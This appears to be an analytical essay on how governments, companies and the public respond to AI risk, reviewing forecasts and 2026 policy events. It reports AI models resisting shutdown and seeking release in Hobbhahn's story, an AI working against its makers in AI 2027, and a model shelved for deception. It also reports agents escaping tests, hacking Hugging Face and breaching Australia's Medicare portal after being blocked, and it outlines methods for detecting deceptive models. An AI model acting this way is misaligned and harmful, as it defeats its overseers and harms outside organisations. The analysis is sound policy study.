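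He also argued that experts judge how far off an invention is by how hard their own work feels. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he produced one. In a survey of 352 AI specialists, one group gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. Another group, asked a similar question about occupations instead of tasks, gave 121 years, so many of them probably had no settled forecast.

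In the essay, Yudkowsky allowed for a general panic, but expected it to come at an arbitrary time and to focus on fairly trivial dangers. Public alarm about AI since 2023 therefore doesn't refute him. He claims that there will be no agreed moment to act, which would lengthen the first part of the response lag, the time experts take to agree.

He is less convincing when he infers that people will act too late or not at all. Biologists paused some recombinant DNA experiments without agreeing that the work was dangerous, and American shoppers gave up CFC sprays before anybody had measured a loss of ozone. A single nervous student can also report a fire, whereas restraining AI may take several companies or governments, each of which hesitates until it is sure the others will act too. The fire alarm argument therefore explains why rivals might fail to coordinate better than it shows that nobody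 will pay attention.

### Would the world's leaders cope?

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, asked in *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* (2013) whether political and business leaders would handle human-level AI well without special efforts by people like Yudkowsky and Bostrom. He set out a hopeful argument and credited its basic structure to the researcher Carl Shulman. He did not endorse the argument, and said that Shulman might not accept the details.

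The argument starts from the claim that visible signs will precede advanced AI, because performance in fields such as speech and vision mostly improves smoothly. Leaders who see the signs will probably take safety measures. They took effective measures against asteroids and spend heavily on fighting climate change, and safety serves their selfish interests more clearly with AI than with the climate. These measures will probably be enough, because leaders can find the best experts by simple means, such as looking for Nobel prizes, and early AIs can help make later ones safe.

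Muehlhauser doubted every step. He put the chance that AI would arrive without visible signs above 10 per cent, thought leaders often failed to act despite plenty of warning, and expected their measures to fall short. One reader also objected to the comparison with climate change. A laboratory that slows down bears the expense and the risk of not being first, while everybody shares the benefit, as when a country cuts its emissions.

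Some invented numbers show which step matters most. Suppose the chance of visible signs is 90 per cent, the chance that leaders respond to them is 80 per cent, and the chance that their response is good enough is 50 per cent. Then the chance of success is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 36 per cent.

AI has improved in public view since Muehlhauser wrote, so visible signs are now close to certain. But raising the probability of visible signs from 90 to 100 per cent only brings the total to 40 per cent. Most of the risk in this example comes from inadequate measures, and more attention does not necessarily improve them.

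That June, Muehlhauser answered his own question with "probably not" in *Elites and AI* (2013), which collected other people's opinions. Several of the pessimists he quoted did not expect leaders to ignore the danger. The cryptographer Wei Dai thought leaders might try to slow AI down at the last minute, probably too late. The economist James Miller imagined American and Chinese leaders who understand the danger and desperately want an agreement, but race anyway because each fears losing to the other.

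Miller also thought the danger might attract private investors. He compared AI to a racehorse with poor odds, in a race where the world ends if she loses. A gambler should bet everything on her, because the money would be worthless if she lost. This reasoning works only for an investor who believes that others will build the AI anyway. If no one would build it without the investor's money, investing also creates the risk of disaster. Hanson called Miller's assumptions extreme but did not say why.

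The optimists in the collection also relied on incentives. Anna Salamon, another MIRI researcher, pointed out that nobody benefits if an AI kills everyone, so rivals have a strong reason to solve the problem together. The researcher Paul Christiano expected each problem of controlling AI to be only slightly harder than the one before, with only slightly higher stakes, so developers could learn as they went. His view depends much more on gradual progress than on wise leaders.

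### Would people forget an AI disaster?

In late 2022 the researcher Marius Hobbhahn published a story about how AI might develop over the coming decades. In the story, hackers in the 2030s steal a drug company's AI and release it to the public, and somebody uses it to make a germ and spreads it at an airport in Dubai. About 1,000 people die, and the outbreak stops only because the germ kills its victims too quickly to spread. Another AI tries to set up a cult that will free it, and a medical AI resists being switched off until people destroy the building. The public worries about such incidents but soon forgets them, as it would have forgotten an oil spill in the 2010s or a crypto scam in 2022, and no major law follows the attack in Dubai.

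Schubert replied that people understand oil spills, and that one spill doesn't make them fear a series of worse ones. An AI that caused such harm would be new, poorly understood and getting more powerful every year, so he expected people to react very differently. Slovic's surveys support him, since he found that people are most alarmed by unfamiliar hazards that could kill many at once. People don't always forget oil spills either, and the United States passed a law after the Exxon Valdez spill.

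Hobbhahn's story includes indifference, but he also imagines the public demanding control of AI companies, as it did with banks after 2008. Governments respond with laws that achieve almost nothing, because AI is hard to define, the companies have friends in government, and politicians need the tax revenue. A bill to require safety audits grows to cover social inequality and autonomous weapons as well.

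Schubert disagreed with this too, because he thought Hobbhahn overrated economic incentives, underrated governments, and gave weak reasons for expecting governments' response to be so misdirected. He added that how much the public worries and how well governments perform are fairly independent, and that Hobbhahn was pessimistic about both.

Schubert's case is stronger on public worry than on government performance. Nohrstedt and colleagues found that natural disasters do not generally lead to better policy. Covid killed millions of people, but in 2026 the American government was still deciding which dangerous biological experiments to stop funding.

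By April 2023, Hobbhahn expected many of the events he had placed in the 2030s to happen before 2030. That would give governments less time to write good laws. It would also weaken his assumption that the public forgets alarming incidents, because several within a few years are harder to forget than the same number spread over twenty.

### Barnett's charge and his forecast

Barnett argued in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023) that many stories about AI disaster depend on "the assumption of an inattentive humanity". In these stories, society does nothing serious about the danger unless a small circle of AI safety researchers steps in. A commenter suggested that this circle, much of it in the San Francisco Bay Area, leaned libertarian and already had a low opinion of governments.

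Barnett himself assumed that people think ahead and often listen to well-informed experts. He cited the reaction to AI in 2023, when scientists, legislators and heads of government took up the subject although AI had done little harm. He thought impressive new language models, rather than lobbying by his own circle, had prompted this reaction. If so, more capable models should draw more attention without anyone organising it.

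His next premise is that AI will improve continuously and noticeably over several years, so researchers can demonstrate and study failures in weaker models before stronger ones arrive. Someone who expects a fast takeoff would reject this premise, but the rest of the argument depends on it because regulators cannot adapt to evidence that appears all at once.

Barnett also assumes that people naturally care about not being killed by AI. This is hard to dispute, but the governments Miller describes care about it too and still race. Barnett's premises make a strong case that people will want to act, but a weaker one that countries will be able to act together.

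He gave a forecast that others can check. He put the probability at 60 to 90 per cent that the United States would adopt AI safety rules before 2035 that include sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. Deception here means that an AI hides its real aims from the people testing it. Regulators might require companies to

- test the model in a simulated world,
- question it after altering its internal settings, as if it were drunk,
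- have a second model act as a lie detector,
- search its internal workings for hidden motives, or
- make many slightly different copies, in the hope that an honest one exposes the rest.

Barnett's forecast is about whether these rules will exist, and he did not claim that any of them would be foolproof. The forecast could therefore come true without the risk falling at all. Suppose there is a 75 per cent chance of such rules, the middle of his range, and a 40 per cent chance that they would catch a dangerous deception. The chance of an effective response is then 30 per cent.

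Barnett's forecast gives a 75 per cent chance of adoption over eleven years. If the chance is the same every year, that is about 12 per cent a year, or 40 per cent by late 2027. Someone who expects dangerous AI by then could accept the forecast and still think the rules will more likely than not come too late.

One of the main replies Barnett discussed is that alignment, the problem of making an AI's aims match what people intend, may be so hard that no normal amount of regulation would be enough. He saw no strong evidence for this, and expected regulators to tighten the rules if evidence appeared. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he writes that he finds the optimistic view of alignment persuasive because checking an AI's work is usually easier than doing it, so people can correct a model slightly more capable than themselves and then use it to help align the next one. If he is right, even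 mediocre regulation might be enough. A pessimist about alignment could still accept his view of how governments would respond.

Another reply is that regulators will miss the hard part of the problem. When Barnett asked Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, which policies he still did not expect, Habryka said he did not expect any testing system that a deceptive AI could not fool. Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes a slow catastrophe in which machine learning makes people better at getting whatever they can measure. Even if everyone involved was paying close attention, a regulator could contribute to it by rewarding companies for high scores on safety tests that no longer indicated safe behaviour.

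Barnett was more worried about hasty, badly designed rules than about having none. His example was the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which made it illegal to bypass digital locks even for purposes that didn't infringe copyright. Some people think the law discouraged computer security research worldwide while doing little to protect copyright.

### How much of the disagreement is about society?

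*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a Forecasting Research Institute project that brought together eleven people concerned about AI risk and eleven sceptics to find out why their estimates of the risk differed so much. The concerned group were specialists recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by the wider effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments.

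The participants read, debated and made forecasts for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31 hours. They defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years.

| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
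| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, but their views hardly converged. Rosenberg and colleagues identified four main disagreements about the long term: how soon AI would far exceed people in everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

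Disagreement about the social response could hardly explain the whole gap. If both groups agreed that the risk was 25 per cent without an effective response and zero with one, the concerned group would have to put the chance of an effective response at 20 per cent to arrive at a 20 per cent risk. The sceptics would have to put it at 99.5 per cent to arrive at 0.12 per cent, and few people are that confident in any government.

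Disagreement about the social response could still explain a meaningful part of the gap, because several moderate disagreements multiply. The groups' final estimates differ by a factor of about 167. If a catastrophe requires all four things to go wrong, and the groups differ by the same factor on each, that factor is only about 3.6. For the social response, one group might put the chance of failure at 90 per cent and the other at 25 per cent, which is a large disagreement but an ordinary one in politics.

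Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates during the project. Three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4 that March. They had expected a weaker response than they saw, which is direct evidence of the error Schubert described. But they were only three people, and the researchers had deliberately recruited participants who disagreed strongly, so we can't infer how common the error is among forecasters.

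The sceptics gave low estimates but still took the risk seriously. One wrote that policy should be the same whether the chance of losing most of humanity was 1 per cent or 25 per cent, because both were far too high. A forecaster can therefore expect society to prevent a disaster and still want it to make the effort.

### The politics in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, the best-known recent scenario, does not assume that people are inattentive. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published it in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month as the company uses AI to speed up its own research.

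AI 2027 includes a good deal of politics in its scenario. Ten thousand people protest against AI in Washington in late 2026. The Chinese government concentrates the country's AI research in one project, and its spies steal a model from OpenBrain, the fictional company that leads American AI development. American officials become closely involved with OpenBrain's security and consider attacking Chinese data centres. In October 2027 an employee tells the press that the company's newest AI appears to be working against its makers. The public is furious, foreign governments demand a pause, and the White House puts officials on a committee that oversees the company.

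The committee then has to decide whether to keep using the suspect AI while China is only a few months behind. In one ending, the committee keeps using it, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the committee slows down, brings in outside researchers and builds AIs whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, but a very small group ends up with enormous power.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors make the social response a branch point that decides how their scenario ends. A good response is difficult because there is very little time. The public learns of the danger only after a leak, when AI far beyond human ability is at most a few months away. A new law would take too long, so the choice falls to people who already have authority over the company, much as Frances Kelsey already had the power to hold up thalidomide.

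AI 2027 is weaker as evidence about how likely each ending is. It describes one detailed path with two endings, and readers can't infer a probability from the amount of detail. The earlier protests and public hostility also have little effect on what OpenBrain does. A few months' warning from a less capable model, or a rule requiring the company to report what its newest AI could do, would give public anger more time to influence the company's decisions.

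The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). All its authors now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, the author with the earliest forecast gave only a 50 per cent chance that it would arrive before 2029. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research.

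The exception for a slowdown makes this a conditional forecast, and readers who drop it will misread the prediction, as people did with Kennedy's warning about nuclear powers. Suppose "probably" means 60 per cent without a slowdown, and that a slowdown would reduce the chance to 10 per cent. If a slowdown is 10 per cent likely, the overall chance is

0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 55 per cent.

If AI will reach a given capability by the forecast date unless development slows down, and there is a 40 per cent chance that it won't slow down, then the overall chance of reaching that capability by then is 40 per cent. Leaving out the slowdown matters little to somebody who thinks one is very unlikely, but for somebody who doesn't, it can make an improbable event look probable. The forecast is also about what AI will be able to do, and doesn't directly address whether a catastrophe will follow.

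### Critics who reject determinism

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp accuse people who predict AGI of technological determinism. Writing for AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the effects of automated systems, they object that forecasters first give AGI some probability and then treat it as a fact to which policy must adapt. They argue that people then debate how to make superintelligence safe and stop asking whether anyone should build it.

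The charge of determinism is fair against executives who talk about AGI's arrival as a matter of engineering schedules, but it fits some pessimists badly. Müller and Spielkamp cite Yudkowsky's call to shut down advanced AI development as an example of gloomy determinism, although a call to stop assumes that people have a choice. A forecast that explicitly assumes no slowdown isn't determinist either, because it leaves open whether people will choose one.

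Müller and Spielkamp argue that forecasters leave out a chain of effects in which human rights violations weaken democracy, a weaker democracy makes coordination harder, and society then cannot deal with threats to its existence. They admit that the claim of bias needs more research. But if they are right, the harm AI is doing now could lower the chance of an effective response later, and a forecaster who holds that chance fixed would miss this.

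Governments can also push the technology forward. *How the State Built This AI Moment*, by Tess Doezema and Nina Frahm (The New Atlantis, 2023), criticises what the social scientist Sheila Jasanoff calls the "law-lag narrative", in which technology advances faster than law can adapt. Doezema and Frahm point out that governments have been writing strategies to promote AI since at least 2017. In May 2023, when many people were calling for a pause, the US National Science Foundation announced $140 million for seven new AI research institutes. More government attention may therefore bring more money for AI as well as more rules, so it is not a reliable sign of restraint.

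### Is AI a normal technology?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question the speed that most of these forecasts depend on. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish between inventing new methods, making useful products, and spreading those products through society. Narayanan's slides on the paper, which have the same title, give programming as an example. A language model is the invention and an AI code editor is the product. Adoption starts when individuals use the editor to build simple apps, and people take even longer to change their habits around it.

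Narayanan and Kapoor expect the last stages to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals, because organisations and regulators insist on caution. In their account, much of society's protection therefore comes from ordinary delays that occur whether or not anyone fears a catastrophe, as when a hospital follows its usual rules and spends three years testing a diagnostic program. A forecast that omits these delays has too high a baseline, much as *The Limits to Growth* left out ordinary improvements in technology.

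*AI as Normal Technology* rejects the usual idea of superintelligence as incoherent. Its outline covers accidents, arms races, misuse and AI with the wrong goals, and recommends resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. Resilience means making society better able to withstand failures and attacks, which can help even if nobody manages to restrain the technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is about how quickly society puts AI to consequential use, so the pace of that use is the evidence that tests it. They expect invention to run well ahead of use, so rapid progress in what models can do is consistent with their view. Disappointing progress wouldn't prove them right either. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they were surprised to win supporters merely because one new model, GPT-5, had disappointed people.

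*AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026) suggests that *AI as Normal Technology* is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if that is so, it doesn't show that the essay is wrong. Members of the AI Futures Project have replied in more detail, disputing among other things the essay's claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it safely without aligning its goals.

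The most important disagreement is about where AI has to be adopted. In *AI 2027*, the decisive use of AI takes place inside OpenBrain, the fictional company that makes it. OpenBrain doesn't need a hospital's approval to let an AI write code or run experiments, and it can start using a new model long before the public sees it. Slow adoption by hospitals and courts would therefore limit the economic benefits of AI without delaying the next model. The time and computing power needed for experiments would still limit the company's research.

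Competition also weakens the argument from caution. A bank can wait to adopt AI because the law makes its rivals wait too, but no regulator has authority over rival armies, so a commander who expects the enemy to use AI has less reason to wait. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that armies also dislike unreliable weapons, and that a country gains nothing from a system it can't control. That is true of weapons that fail in testing, but it is harder to apply to a system that works well in every test and gives its owner an advantage for several years before anyone finds out what is wrong with it.

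## How governments, companies and the public have responded to AI

AI has improved fast enough since 2023 to allow a first test of two rival expectations. Barnett expected governments to regulate AI more strictly as it became more capable, while pessimists expected them to act too late or on the wrong problem. One way to compare these expectations is by what each response changed. Some responses limit what companies can build, others set conditions on release, and many only increase disclosure by companies or continue the debate. Conditions on release do little about a system that is already dangerous inside the company that built it.

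### American laws and who gets to make them

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, but none of the leading companies paused. That October President Biden ordered companies training the largest models to tell the government about their work and share the results of safety tests, but his order gave officials no power to block a model. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

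Some US states have passed laws on advanced AI. In September 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have banned companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass harm. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill that instead requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, lists laws in New York and Illinois that also cover the most advanced developers.

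The technology industry and its allies in Washington have tried repeatedly to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. A second attempt, attached to the annual defence bill, also failed (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). In December 2025 Trump told federal agencies to sue states with "onerous" AI laws and limit those states' access to some federal money (Roll Call, *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics*, 2026).

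Members of Congress were worried about AI long before they agreed on how to respond to it. At a House subcommittee discussion in April 2026, Eli Crane, a Republican, asked experts whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) also quotes Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, who said he had no faith that Congress would adopt sensible safeguards.

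In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft bill that would bar states for three years from passing new laws on how companies build AI models. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or an AI acting without meaningful human oversight. Companies that broke the rules could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day.

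The sponsors then divided the draft among several committees. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven bills cleared one committee in July, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September, when Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". The main safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". No American official now has that power, which would also cover unreleased models.

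Other bills go further. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes one from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development until Congress creates an agency to protect the public. Another would require companies to be able to shut down their systems.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Trahan has since rewritten the FRONTIER Act so that stricter state laws would remain in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) dates her outline to 19 November. Over sixteen months, the leading proposal in Congress had changed from a ban on state AI laws to a national minimum that states could exceed.

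The bill may still not become law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 259 Democrats in the new House and 56 in the new Senate. Overriding a Trump veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everybody votes. The Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, and Obernolte has not yet agreed to Trahan's changes. A stricter bill could therefore be less likely to pass than the compromise it replaces.

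### European enforcement and export controls

The European Union has the strongest general powers over AI companies. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers, as The Next Web reported that month. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

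The Commission may soon make its first serious use of these powers. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. The Commission asked both companies for information in October. According to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026), the Commission had their answers by 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that formal investigations could begin that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies.

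It is unclear how far the EU's AI Act applies to unreleased models. Some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told reporters that the EU would not apply its rules during testing, but would apply them if a model left the test environment and affected the European market. If the official's reading is right, the Commission can punish a company after a model escapes but has much less power over the experiment that led to the escape.

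Export controls affect capabilities more directly, but governments mostly aim them at rivals. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, which limits the computing power that Chinese companies can use. It has not done so consistently. Lau and colleagues report that in December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, and that by May officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Members of both parties now want to ban sales of the most advanced chips permanently.

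China proposed export controls of its own on 16 October 2026, covering 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover restricted models deployed overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites or apps. It also exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers. The commerce ministry says one aim is to prevent misuse, but nothing in the proposal stops a Chinese company from building a more powerful model at home. This is consistent with Dafoe's account, since China and the US are both readier to limit a competitor's AI than their own.

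### What companies held back and what investors paid

AI companies have delayed or restricted several models. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected customers because of its skill at hacking. In June it released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

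Both companies lost sales and gave their rivals time by holding back finished models. Their decisions are evidence against the view that competition makes every company release whatever it has. But the delays lasted weeks or months, and both companies kept developing stronger models in the meantime.

In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by American government agencies. In response, the company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This reduces the chance that a test will harm outsiders, but it may also make it harder to test models under realistic conditions.

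OpenAI has put more people to work on safety. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the working time its researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent between January and September 2026, and grew faster after the Hugging Face incident. From September to October, the median researcher's daily use of AI agents rose by 62 per cent, to $2,400 at list prices. The two increases cover different periods and are measured differently, one in hours and the other in dollars, and some of the agents were presumably doing safety research. Still, the figures suggest that OpenAI is increasing both its efforts to control AI and its use of AI to speed up research.

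Investors have remained willing to put money into AI. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, six weeks after it reported Claude's unintended actions. The basic offering raised about $81 billion, and the shares rose 17 per cent on the first day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The offering raised about 270 times as much as the $300 million over three years that Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have given the federal office that oversees AI standards.

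One of the companies involved raised a record sum despite a series of alarming disclosures, with the EU already asking questions. Some of that money will presumably pay for safety research. The share price doesn't show that investors consider regulation unlikely, because they may expect new rules and think the company can cope with them.

### The public and the midterm elections

In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, most American adults said AI is developing too fast. Most voters in November also thought it would do more harm than good, according to exit polls reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

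The clearest political opposition has been to data centres, the buildings full of computers that companies need to train and run AI. In the US midterm elections, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict them and sided against the industry in 40, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. A consulting firm cited in FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) instead counted 44 successful measures. Some measures were bans or temporary halts, while others only limited energy use or advised officials to act.

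AI's effect on the congressional results is less clear. In an NBC exit poll, 23 per cent of voters called AI and data centres crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33 per cent called them a major factor. But voters can call many things a major factor, and the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy all ranked higher, according to Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*.

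*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (The Conversation, 2026) reports that opponents of data centres were more likely to favour Democrats, even after allowing for party, ideology and background. This correlation, from an August survey of 1,000 people, makes it plausible that the issue helped Democrats but can't show how many seats it won them.

Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, promised to make his state the "epicenter of AI development", but later announced that it would issue no new permits for data centres. A campaign group found that officials were still issuing permits. Abbott lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who wants to halt data-centre construction.

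Few voters seem to have been thinking about human extinction. In the August survey, 65 per cent of Americans opposed data centres in their own communities. Asked to explain their views, 28 per cent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent the cost of electricity and water. Another 13 per cent expressed broad distrust of AI or the industry. This fits fairly well with Hobbhahn's story of a society that worries about AI but regulates the wrong thing.

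A response can reduce a danger it was not aimed at. The United States took lead out of most petrol largely because lead ruined the devices that reduced smog. Similarly, if local opposition limits the computing power available for AI, it could slow the technology more than any disclosure law has.

The size of that effect is easy to exaggerate. Texas accounts for about a quarter of the American data-centre capacity due to open by 2030. Suppose that capacity would otherwise double every year, and that Texas blocked all of its share and nobody built a replacement elsewhere. The country would have three-quarters of the capacity it had planned, and the delay would be

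log₂(1 ÷ 0.75) × 12 months ≈ 5 months.

The actual delay would be shorter, because developers would move some projects to other states or countries. Five months could still help someone finish a safety test, but would not change where the technology was heading.

### One warning event: the Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI used an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps without supervision, to find information about public spending on medicine. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. One of the sites it visited was an Australian government website with statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. When the site blocked its access to some of the information, the agent found a way to make the server follow its instructions. It read non-public files and wrote a small test file, but OpenAI found no evidence that it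 had seen patients' records.

Documents given to the Australian parliament, summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), show the response almost day by day.

| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the Medicare portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
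| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September | Government staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the flaw exists | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has been told | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | 97 |
| 10 November | The government promises a regulator and new laws | 144 |

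More than half of the time between the breach and the announcement passed before OpenAI detected the breach. The company found it only because the Hugging Face attack in July had led it to review billions of past agent runs.

OpenAI then chose to wait 29 days before telling the Australian government, and said it had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Government staff were also slow, taking nine days to tell the prime minister's office.

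Experts quoted in TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) say Australia may now require AI companies to report breaches by their own systems, perhaps within the 72-hour deadline that already applies to other companies. If that rule had existed and OpenAI had discovered the breach on 12 August, the government would have known by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The rule would not have shortened the 54 days before that. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they support mandatory reporting, so this part of the plan should meet little resistance.

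The breach drew a strong political reaction. Albanese complained directly to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and called it "completely unacceptable", though he accepted that its direct effects were minor. Within seven weeks of the announcement, his government had accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the planned regulator could fine companies that refuse independent checks of their models. The review also suggested making it a crime to fail to take reasonable steps to stop an AI from causing harm. The police, however, had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation.

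The breach accounts for only part of this response. Mondaq's *Australia Now Has A National AI Plan. Now What?* describes how the Australian government dropped its plan for mandatory rules on high-risk AI in December 2025. The government changed course in July 2026, when Albanese promised national standards, two months before he knew about the breach. The breach made an existing policy effort more urgent, as thalidomide did for American drug law. The ideas about reporting and criminal liability look more like direct effects, because they address what went wrong.

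None of it is law yet. The government plans to introduce its bill in 2027, at least six months after the breach. Australia has little control over what an American company does in its own laboratories, although it can set conditions for doing business in Australia. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (2026) reports that in September Australia joined more than 20 other countries in calling for control of the most advanced models. Three days later, Albanese said at the United Nations, "We can't ignore AI or prevent it."

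### Can legislation keep up?

METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's latest report, put the best public models at up to 27 hours and found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued through a legislative process of two years, the horizon would grow by a factor of

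2^(24 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 2^6.7 ≈ 100.

A model that could do 27 hours of work when a legislator drafted a bill would be able to do about 2,700 hours by the time the bill passed, which is well over a year of full-time work. This projection depends heavily on the doubling time, and METR (2026) found slower doubling over longer periods in a January analysis.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth over two years |
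|---|---|---|
| METR's whole record, to January 2026 | 196 days | 13 times |
| 2023 to January 2026 | 131 days | 48 times |
| METR's November 2026 estimate | 3.6 months | 100 times |

Even the slowest of these rates is fast compared with the pace of a parliament. But the comparison leaves out a lot, including how test tasks differ from real work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and that horizons for other valuable work probably vary enormously. The task times are also for someone new to the project, who works more slowly than someone who knows it well.

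AI models do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Their 50 per cent horizon, the length of task they complete half the time, was therefore probably only a few hours on the company's own research, about a tenth of METR's highest figure. Ramez Naam uses a stricter standard of 80 per cent success in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He calculates that agents meet it on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI, and that the gap between their performance on real work and the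 forecasts is growing.

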